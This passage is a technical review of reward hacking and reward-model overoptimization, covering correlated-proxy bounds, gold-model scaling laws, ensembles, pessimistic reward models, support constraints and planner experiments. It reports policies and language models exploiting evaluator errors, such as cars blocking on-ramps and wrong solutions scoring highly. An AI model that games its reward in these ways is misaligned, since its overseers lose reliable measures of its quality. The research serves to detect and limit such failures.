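Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore propose limiting the actor's occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. They study proxy rewards, which are written or learned substitutes for the true reward. In one of their traffic simulations, the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles and the true goal is short journeys. The two are correlated when people drive normally, but a policy trained on the proxy makes self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway speeds up while cars queued on the ramps wait indefinitely.

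Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the situations that the starting policy encounters. Measuring each reward's gain in units of its own standard deviation under that policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures. The proof uses Cauchy–Schwarz in the same way as the bound for a single choice. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1 guarantee a true gain of at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the true reward could fall by 0.25.

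They also prove that a penalty on the difference between the policies' action probabilities in each state can't give such a guarantee in general, whether it uses KL, χ² or another measure of the same family. Part of their counterexample has a good state and a bad state, and the proxy scores the bad one higher. From the good state, the starting policy moves to the bad one with 1% probability per step and can never return. The new policy doubles this to 2%, a KL divergence of only 0.004 nats in the good state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bad state's share of the time spent in these two states rises from a half to two thirds. With longer horizons, an even smaller change per step has the same effect.

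Something similar happened in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had action probabilities close to the starting policy's, but it let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

The next table compares both kinds of χ² penalty. Each number is a true reward, and higher is better:

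| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The occupancy penalty helped most in glucose control, where small changes build up over time. In traffic, the two penalties gave similar results. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer with only the proxy could not do. For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, the two penalties are identical, because the response does not affect which prompt comes next.

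The theorem limits losses more reliably than it guarantees gains. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which a better policy exists but the bound never guarantees any gain. Using the bound also requires knowing or estimating the correlation r, and it does not apply if the actor ever enters a situation that the starting policy never enters. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework, which defines reward hacking as getting a lower true reward than the starting policy.

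Occupancy is also harder to measure than action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the density ratios by training a second network to tell the two policies' experiences apart. To do this, they repeatedly run the new policy in the simulator. With only a fixed log, nobody can observe where the new actor would go, so its occupancy has to be predicted from the same limited data that trained the critic.

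## How is reward-model overoptimization limited, and is the problem the same?

Occupancy is not a concern for a language model that writes one response to each prompt, so researchers can measure directly how far it has moved from its starting point. Several groups have also measured how its true quality changes as it moves. Most of this work is on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with that model.

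### The gold-model experiments

Tracking true quality with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. Its score counted as the truth. The experiment had three steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better one in each of 100,000 pairs.
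2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on these labels.
3. The researchers optimized the language model against a small reward model, either with best-of-N or with reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores.

The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's gold score to 0. Two formulas fit the gold score well, with constants α and β that depend on the reward model (this β is not the behaviour policy):

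| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N. The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion candidates, so the compute best-of-N needs limits the damage it can do. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because further training can keep increasing the KL.

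Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" connects its two constants, α and β, with two variants of Goodhart's law. If the reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, part of every gain in its score would come from that noise, but the gold score would never fall. If the noise varied as much as the true reward, half of each gain would be real. The paper therefore attributes the fall, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when responses leave the range on which the reward model was trained. Heavy-tailed noise could also make the gold score fall, so the cause can't be determined from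 the shape of the curve alone.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many labels improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same labels four times did not improve it. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

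This pattern also appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as χPO, train the language model on the comparisons themselves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures the quality of models trained this way by how often GPT-4 prefers their responses. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL.

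The gold model is also a learned evaluator, so these experiments measure how far a small reward model departs from a large one. They miss any errors the two models share about what people want.

### Why a KL penalty acted like early stopping

RLHF usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward model's score to keep the language model near its starting point. Gao and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty and plotted the gold score against KL. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, but at any KL the gold score was the same with or without a penalty. Stopping an unpenalized run at the same KL would have given an equally good model.

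At the same KL, the penalized runs scored higher on the small reward model but had no higher gold score, so the extra points came from the reward model's errors. The penalized runs probably scored higher because some of an unpenalized run's KL comes from changes that affect neither score. The penalty discourages such changes, so more of the KL comes from changes that raise the reward model's score.

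Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a model scored partway through training may not be the best one possible for its KL, so they train to rough convergence at each penalty strength instead. This objection doesn't explain the result here, because the penalized runs were already better optimized, as measured by the reward model's score.

Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF, which already limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This built-in limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why.

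If the penalty is a form of early stopping, someone still has to decide where to stop, and in practice there is no gold score to show the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from the number of labels. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the average true reward can rise by at most

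σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The best of n normal draws is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, so a larger K stops helping at about ln(2pM). Ten times as many labels therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37%.

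Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each number of comparisons M, they found the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula.

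The ceiling applies no matter how the reward model is trained, but only if responses are as unrelated as the theory assumes. A real reward model can learn something about a response from similar ones, so better reward models may achieve more with the same labels.

### Ensembles of reward models

One way to detect a reward model's errors is to train several and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose one of the five badly overrates response B:

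| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | −1.25 |

The mean favours B, while the two cautious rules favour A.

Their experiments followed the gold-model design, except that in some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human judges often disagree about that much. With best-of-N and up to 12,500 candidates, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but taking the mean still led to it when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

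PPO was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. Early stopping would also lower the final score if it came before the gold score peaked.

Reward models trained from the same pretrained model can share its errors. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when one reward model was used to select the best of several responses, the others scored that response lower, and those with different pretraining scored it lowest. On two of the three tasks, two reward models with different pretraining ranked different responses highest out of 16 more than half the time. These differences grew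 as a language model was trained against one of the reward models.

High accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can withstand optimization. The result also suggests that the models in an ensemble should differ in their pretraining, which takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues' five reward models all started from the same pretrained network. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, ensembles with varied pretraining outperformed those with shared pretraining, and both outperformed single reward models.

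None of the ensembles removed errors that all the members shared, because there is no disagreement to penalize when every member scores the same habit too highly. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

Critics had already shown the same weakness in the BCQ experiments, where agreement among them did not keep the actor near the expert's actions.

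### Pessimistic reward models

Another approach is to train a single reward model to give conservative scores to the responses that optimization would select. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and repeat two steps. They use the model to pick the best of 64 responses, then adjust it to lower the scores of these winners relative to a reference model's responses, while keeping it accurate at predicting the human comparisons. The accuracy requirement stops the reward model from giving every winner a very low score.

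This closely resembles CQL, since both methods penalize the evaluator for high scores that the data don't require.

Xu and colleagues then trained a language model with PPO to summarize online posts. Another language model judged how often its summaries were better than human ones:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
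| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Pessimism made the KL penalty unnecessary, and even slightly harmful. The best result came at a KL of 114 nats, so a large KL isn't dangerous in itself. But an ordinary reward model with a penalty did almost as well, so the main benefit of pessimism on this task was the freedom to move further from the reference model. The jump from 7.2% to 40.2% is compatible with early stopping, because the two models are at very different distances from the reference model.

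The advantage was clearer when the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The pessimistic method reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0% for the best of the other methods. The model that had labelled the training data also scored the results, so the score was the true objective. Both experiments were small, and the summarization study used models with about a billion parameters.

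Yu and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty for unfamiliar responses when choosing among N candidates. This worked well on school mathematics, where they had trained the part that detects unfamiliar responses. They also tried it on harder mathematics problems and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, without retraining it:

| How the response was chosen | Hard mathematics: peak | Hard mathematics: N = 512 | BigBench-Hard: peak | BigBench-Hard: N = 512 |
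|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Familiarity only | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on both tests, but ignoring the reward model worked best. Similarly, behaviour cloning beat BCQ on expert data. When the evaluator is poor enough, imitating typical behaviour is safest.

Part of the gain from familiarity may also come from favouring correctly formatted answers, since typical responses follow the required format. Yu and colleagues show a long, wrong solution that ignored this format, yet the reward model rated it above 99.8% of the others.

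### A support constraint for language models

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the support idea from offline reinforcement learning directly to language models. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The behaviour policy β gives the probability of each next token in the reward model's training data.

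The method, BSPO, works as follows:

1. The reward model trains both to score responses and to predict the next token in its training data. The second output is the estimate of β.
2. During PPO, the critic checks the probability that β gives to each token the actor writes.
3. If the probability is above 0.0001, the critic uses its ordinary target. Otherwise the target is −15, which is lower than the value of any real response.

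The actor therefore learns to avoid unsupported tokens, while supported tokens keep their ordinary values unless they are likely to lead to an unsupported one later.

In theory, Dai and colleagues count a token as supported if its probability is above zero. But a language model gives every token some probability, so that rule would exclude nothing. In practice, the choice of threshold determines which tokens are excluded. BSPO did well with thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001 but improved more slowly with 0.001 or 0.0000001. A high threshold can reject ordinary text. If 0.1% of the tokens sampled from β fall below the threshold, 26% of 300-token responses from β contain at least one such token.

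The threshold also does little to limit how improbable a whole response can be. Twenty consecutive tokens with a probability of 0.001 each would all pass, although β would generate that sequence only once in 10⁶⁰ attempts.

Dai and colleagues tested whether support predicts reliability by comparing the reward model's preferences with a gold model's in three training runs. The two models agreed on 72–76% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58–62% otherwise. Guessing would give 50%. A lack of support is thus a useful warning sign, but the reward model still ranked about a quarter of the supported pairs incorrectly.

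In the main experiments, BSPO's gold score kept rising throughout training with reward models of three sizes, while most of the alternatives overoptimized. BSPO also remained effective at larger KL values than training with a KL penalty did. In a further test, GPT-4o replaced the gold model and judged how often each method's responses beat the starting model's:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
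|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the lowest score in an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Dai and colleagues prove that BSPO's idealized version converges to the supported policy that is best according to the reward model. If the reward model overrates a supported response, the theorem therefore implies that the actor will learn to write it. The experiments suggest that such errors did little harm over 158 steps, but they don't rule out greater harm with longer training.

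### Where the two problems are the same

Critics and reward models share a selection problem, in which an optimizer searches for high scores from an evaluator that is accurate mainly near some reference policy. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal policy in both cases multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(score/λ). In weighted regression, the reference is β and the score is the critic's advantage. In RLHF, the reference is the starting language model and the score comes from the reward model. Aouad and colleagues applied this formula directly to 8,192 responses per prompt, and the peak gold score grew with the number of labels in the same way as with best-of-N.

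Some offline methods, such as BCQ, use a form of best-of-N. FQL's performance fell as its number of candidates grew, just as the gold score falls when N is too large in best-of-N.

The safeguards correspond closely too:

| Safeguard | With a critic | With a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Stay near a reference policy | TD3+BC, weighted regression | KL penalty |
| Use low estimates from several evaluators | Lower of two critics | Lowest score in an ensemble |
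| Lower the scores of selected options | CQL | Xu and colleagues' method |
| Avoid unsupported actions | BEAR, SPOT | BSPO |

### Where they differ

A reward model usually stays fixed while the language model trains against it. The reward model's errors can do more harm as the language model learns to exploit them, but this training doesn't change them. This may be why two constants are enough to describe the gold score's rise and fall. A critic in offline reinforcement learning, by contrast, keeps training on targets that depend on the actor's choices, so the actor influences the errors it later exploits.

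A critic's errors can also grow much larger than a reward model's. If a reward model overrates a finished response by 0.1, the response's score is only 0.1 too high, whereas bootstrapping can multiply a critic's small errors many times over. PPO also trains a critic, but that critic keeps learning from new responses, which correct its predictions of the reward model's score without fixing any errors in the reward model itself.

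The reference policy is easier to work with in RLHF than in offline reinforcement learning, where engineers usually have to estimate β. In RLHF, they can calculate the exact probability that the starting model gives to any response and sample as many responses from it as they need.

Knowing the starting model exactly doesn't show where the reward model is reliable. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the comparisons used to train the reward model often involve responses from some other model. A KL penalty then keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model may lack data. Dai and colleagues had to estimate β, the policy that produced the training responses, to find where the reward model has data. In offline reinforcement learning, staying near β also keeps the policy near the critic's training data, because β produced that data.

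The most practical difference is that people can repair a reward model by labelling new responses from the current policy. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a total distance d into k equal stages and training a new reward model before each. If α and β are the same in every stage and the stage distances add up to d, the final gold score rises by βd · ln k. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one stage gives a gold score of 3.1 and four stages give 7.3. They did not test this formula, and they expect it to fail when the stages are too short.

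Which responses the new labels cover probably matters as much as how many labels there are. Aouad and colleagues' labels all cover responses from the starting model, and even 500 times as many raise their theoretical ceiling only modestly. In Ostrovski and colleagues' Atari experiments, by contrast, even a small share of the agent's own play helped substantially.

Offline reinforcement learning rules out this repair by definition, because it doesn't allow new data to be collected. A person can reject a bad response just by reading it, but someone has to take an action to get new data on it.

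## What happened when experimenters used a wrong reward or searched harder?

Experimenters have tested how much harm a bad evaluator does when nobody can collect new data to correct it. Some trained offline algorithms on plainly wrong rewards, and this often did surprisingly little harm. Others kept a learned evaluator fixed and searched harder for actions it scored highly, which sometimes ruined a policy that had succeeded every time.

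### Training on a wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents, most of them on altered datasets. They replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward, then evaluated the trained policies on the true reward. The five algorithms were CQL, IQL, Decision Transformer, and two actor-critic methods, ATAC and PSPI, which push the critic's value for the actor's choices as low as the data reasonably allow.

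The table shows ATAC's D4RL scores:

| Data | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, several policies from one training run | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, partly trained policy | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
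| HalfCheetah, partly trained policy and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On Hopper data from a partly trained policy, training with each of the three wrong rewards scored about 40 points higher than behaviour cloning, and also higher than training with the true reward. With wrong rewards on the same data, PSPI scored between 88 and 93, IQL between 53 and 63, and CQL between 37 and 89. Decision Transformer scored about 63 whatever the reward.

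The negated reward produced the strangest results. Hopper's true reward is 1 for every step the robot stays up, plus an amount for forward speed, so the negated reward penalizes staying up. The random policy fell after 22 steps on average. ATAC, trained on that policy's data with the negated reward, stayed up for an average of 959 steps out of 1,000. Its score of only 30.5 suggests it mostly stood still.

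Li and colleagues found a similar but less consistent pattern on 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. ATAC inserted a peg successfully 82% of the time with the true reward and 83–92% with the wrong ones, compared with 58% for behaviour cloning. It opened a drawer successfully 72% of the time with the true reward and 35–69% with the wrong ones, compared with 88% for behaviour cloning.

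### Why staying within the data was enough

Li and colleagues attribute these results to pessimism combined with a bias in the data. A pessimistic algorithm gives a very low value to anything outside the data, so the actor learns to stay within the data, whatever the recorded rewards are.

Suppose the algorithm assigns a value of −200 to leaving the data, the discount factor is 0.99, and every recorded reward is zero. Leaving after 10 steps is then worth −200 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −181, and leaving after 500 steps is worth about −1.3, so the actor does best by staying as long as it can. If every recorded reward is −1 instead, staying forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100 and leaving after 10 steps is worth about −190, so staying is still better. But if the algorithm assigned leaving a value of only −50 with these same rewards, the actor would do best to leave at once, so the pessimism has to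 be strong relative to the rewards to keep the actor in the data.

Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct. It produces good behaviour only if the policies that can stay within the data are good. In Hopper and Walker2d, a run ends when the robot falls, so the long runs in the log mostly have high returns. An actor that stays within the data for 1,000 steps must therefore keep its balance. Li and colleagues prove that if every policy that stays within the data in the long run is close to optimal, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns a near-optimal policy even from a wrong reward. The theorem assumes plenty of data and does not account for the difficulty of finding such a policy in practice.

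Staying within the data in the long run is a stronger requirement than choosing a recorded action at each step. Li and colleagues show the difference in a small grid world with a key and lava, where recorded runs stop as soon as they touch the lava. Behaviour cloning fails because a recorded action can lead to a place where the recorded runs stop. A pessimistic algorithm reaches the key with all three wrong rewards because the agent can stay at the key indefinitely.

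This suggests that we could train safe policies simply by deleting every unsafe step from the log and relying on pessimism to keep the policy from taking such steps. Li and colleagues tried this with ATAC on 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, and it met the benchmark's safety limit on nine of them. The best specialized algorithm for each dataset, which had access to the full data and a cost target, met the limit on seven. Both did badly on most of the tasks that involve moving in a circle.

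### Does the constraint protect, or does the reward hardly matter?

The negated reward is a better test of protection than a zero reward, which gives the actor nothing to exploit. Every HalfCheetah run in the log lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so staying within the data doesn't favour the better runners. When the log mixed data from an expert and a partly trained policy, ATAC scored 41.0 with the negated reward, almost the same as the average return of 40.7 in the partly trained policy's data alone. It had apparently learned to imitate the worse of the two. Staying near the data kept ATAC from doing much worse than the partly trained policy, but didn't stop it from giving up the expert's behaviour.

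With more varied data, a wrong reward can do more harm. On HalfCheetah data from a random policy, CQL scored 30.7 with the true reward and −5.4 with the negated one, which is worse than acting at random. Varied data make the critic's values more accurate for a given reward, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues' grid experiments suggested, but they also make the result depend more on having the right reward.

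Two features of the experiments complicate the comparison. Li and colleagues chose the strength of the pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward, using the true scores of trial runs. Someone with only a wrong reward can't do that. They also deleted the final step of each fall from the Hopper and Walker2d datasets with wrong rewards. Otherwise, falling would have counted as familiar behaviour.

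The deletions explain some of the most surprising scores. When Li and colleagues deleted the same steps but kept the true reward, ATAC's score on the random Hopper data rose from 5.6 to 18.8, so the deletion produced much of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards there. The deletion also accounts for CQL's low scores with wrong rewards on Walker2d data from a partly trained policy. CQL scored 81.4 with the original data and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong rewards, but it scored only 2.1 with the true reward and the same steps deleted. Li and colleagues suggest that its training became unstable without the records of falls.

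Other researchers had already noticed that some benchmarks need little reward information. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced the rewards in many D4RL datasets with zeros or a constant, and often got policies as good as or better than those trained on the true rewards. An earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), tested weighted regression, BCQ, BEAR and CQL, and attributed the result to these algorithms' similarity to behaviour cloning. That explanation works for expert data, but it can't explain why ATAC did so much better than behaviour cloning on Hopper.

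The reward mattered more when the log covered many different tasks. In one dataset, an agent travels to random places in a maze, and removing the reward made the trained policies much worse. Shin and colleagues also built a task in which a simulated robot must circle a maze anticlockwise, although the log contains only journeys between random points. The robot learned to do this from a small number of human comparisons between recorded segments. Imitating the log would not have produced this behaviour, because no recorded journey makes a complete circuit.

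A high score on Hopper or Walker2d is therefore weak evidence that a method uses its critic well. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the same problem for methods that learn rewards from preferences, which researchers have mostly tested on D4RL. Li and colleagues recommend also training every offline method on wrong rewards, to find out how much of its score comes from the data alone.

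### Sampling more actions

Changing the reward doesn't change how hard a method searches. Methods that sample several actions and use the critic to choose among them let experimenters keep the reward fixed and search harder, because drawing more candidates gives the critic's errors more chances to affect the choice.

In *EMaQ*, Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020) simplified BCQ by removing the network that adjusts its candidates. Their method draws N actions from a model of the behaviour policy and takes the one with the highest value, both to compute the critic's targets and to act. They prove that if the values are exact, a larger N never gives a worse policy. They tested seven values of N from 5 to 400 on simulated locomotion tasks. On some datasets, returns rose with N, as the theory predicts. On data that mixed a partly trained policy with an expert, returns were high for small N and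 tended to fall as N grew. A few datasets gave erratic results.

The choice of model for proposing actions made a large difference. With a VAE, returns were lower and never rose steadily with N, even though the VAE imitated the recorded behaviour about as well as the better model did. This is probably because a few bad proposals hardly affect how well a model imitates but can greatly affect which action is selected. If 1% of a model's proposals are out-of-distribution actions, a set of 5 candidates has a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 400 has a 98% chance.

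A later experiment supports this explanation. In *IDQL*, Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) trained a critic as in IQL, using only recorded actions. A diffusion model proposed N candidate actions only when the agent acted, so N could not affect the critic. With a well-regularized network in the diffusion model, a larger N improved the locomotion scores and barely changed the AntMaze scores. With a simpler network that produced more outliers, a larger N lowered the scores, especially on AntMaze.

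Strong selection by a critic can therefore be harmless if the candidates resemble the data. The critic must also be accurate enough, as FQL's decline with more candidates showed.

### A planner that searches harder

Bakshi and Bose ran the most direct test of search strength. They used a planner that chooses each action in four steps:

1. A policy cloned from demonstrations or logged data proposes its next 20 actions.
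2. The planner makes 256 copies of this plan and adds random noise to each.
3. A reward model trained on preferences scores every copy, and each copy gets a weight proportional to exp(score/λ).
4. The robot takes the first action of the weighted average plan, and the planner starts again.

A lower λ means a harder search. The planner used the true simulator to predict each plan's outcome, so it made no errors about the robot's movements.

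The reward models for HalfCheetah and Hopper came from 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons each. For the robot-arm tasks, Bakshi and Bose used their own judgements and artificial labels from a noisy version of the true reward. The table gives true returns, with the number of successful runs in brackets. "Gentle" means λ = 3 and "hard" means λ = 0.01.

| Controller | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 artificial labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate-slide, 500 artificial labels |
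|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Hard search, learned reward | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |

With human labels, hard search never opened the drawer, and its return was 76% lower than that of the cloned policy it started from. Hard search with the true reward improved on the cloned policy on every task except Hopper, so the losses on the other tasks came from the reward model. In Hopper, some of the loss came from planning only 20 steps ahead, which can miss a later fall.

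On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the true return first rose and then fell as the weights moved away from equal, much like the gold scores in the language-model experiments. On the drawer and plate-slide tasks, it fell from the start. The one clear exception was the window-opening task, where search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of how many labels Bakshi and Bose used. Adding noise to the cloned policy's plans did relatively little harm on that task, and the reward model was good enough to more than make up for it.

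The planner also failed when it used a learned model of the robot's movements instead of the simulator. With a reward model that scored camera images, the robot opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs when the planner searched hard.

Searching harder also lowered reward when there was no planning ahead. Bakshi and Bose drew N noisy copies of the cloned policy's next action and took the one scored highest by a model trained on 500 artificial comparisons. On the drawer task, reward fell from 755 with a single noisy action per step to 530 with the best of 16. On plate-slide, it fell from 878 to 375, and the best of 4 was already worse than a single noisy action. When the model was trained on 2,000 comparisons, choosing the highest-scoring action helped at every N they tried.

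These proposals stay near the cloned policy but can fall outside the data. The noise can produce actions that no recorded policy would take, and 20 noisy steps can lead to unfamiliar states. In one run with artificial labels, the planner raised the arm into a part of the workspace outside the data. The experiment therefore tests staying close to the data without enforcing a support constraint.

### Why high accuracy gave no warning

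The reward model trained on 300 human comparisons had the highest accuracy on comparisons held back from training, 97%, but it was the worst one to plan with. Bakshi and Bose traced the problem to 55 pairs that the person had marked "can't tell". Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, but never when they used only the pairs the person had decided, also in their true order. A planner mostly chooses among similar plans, so the reward model has to correctly rank the same pairs that people find hard to judge.

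A reward model's accuracy on recorded behaviour was nearly unrelated to its accuracy on the planner's proposals. The model trained on 500 artificial drawer labels judged 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. The Hopper model's scores had a correlation with the true reward of 0.08 on single recorded steps but 0.66 on the proposals.

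The failures also took two forms. On the drawer task with artificial labels, the reward model's score for the executed run rose while the true return fell, which fits extremal Goodhart. On the drawer task with human labels, and on plate-slide, the score for the executed run fell too. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step, where the planner keeps choosing plans that look good because of errors, and the predicted score disappears when it plans again. They present both explanations as interpretations, not proven mechanisms.

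### Which fixes helped

None of the fixes was best on every task:

| Fix | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, artificial labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate-slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (hard search) | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| χ² weights | 364 | 303 | 480 (5/10) | 211 (0/10) | 448 (7/10) |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
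| χ² weights on an ensemble's mean | 485 | 448 | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |
| Calibrated search | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

The cautious ensemble uses the mean score of five reward models minus one standard deviation. It worked well on the drawer with artificial labels, where the arm had been reaching unfamiliar states and the five models gave those states different scores. It barely helped with human labels, probably because the models all made the same mistake. The χ² weights favour the top plans less strongly than exponential weights do, but at the same KL divergence from equal weights, both kinds gave similar true returns. The χ² weights therefore helped mainly because they made the search weaker.

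Calibrated search sets its strength from the χ² bound, which requires the spread of the reward model's errors on the planner's proposals. To estimate it, someone ranks 100 pairs of those proposals. If the reward model agrees with a share c of the rankings, its estimated correlation with the true return is

ρ = sin(π(c − ½))

The estimated error spread is √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores, assuming that scores and true returns are jointly normal. Agreement on 90% of pairs gives ρ = 0.95 and an error spread of 31% of the scores' spread, which allows a fairly hard search. Agreement on 75% gives ρ = 0.71 and an error spread of 71%. When agreement is 50% or lower, the rule turns the search off and gives every plan equal weight.

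This was the safest fix, and it succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate-slide tasks. With human labels, it always turned the search off. But on the two arm tasks with artificial labels, it kept only 86–94% of the cloned policy's return, so running the cloned policy would have been better there. It also lost some of the gain from search on the window task.

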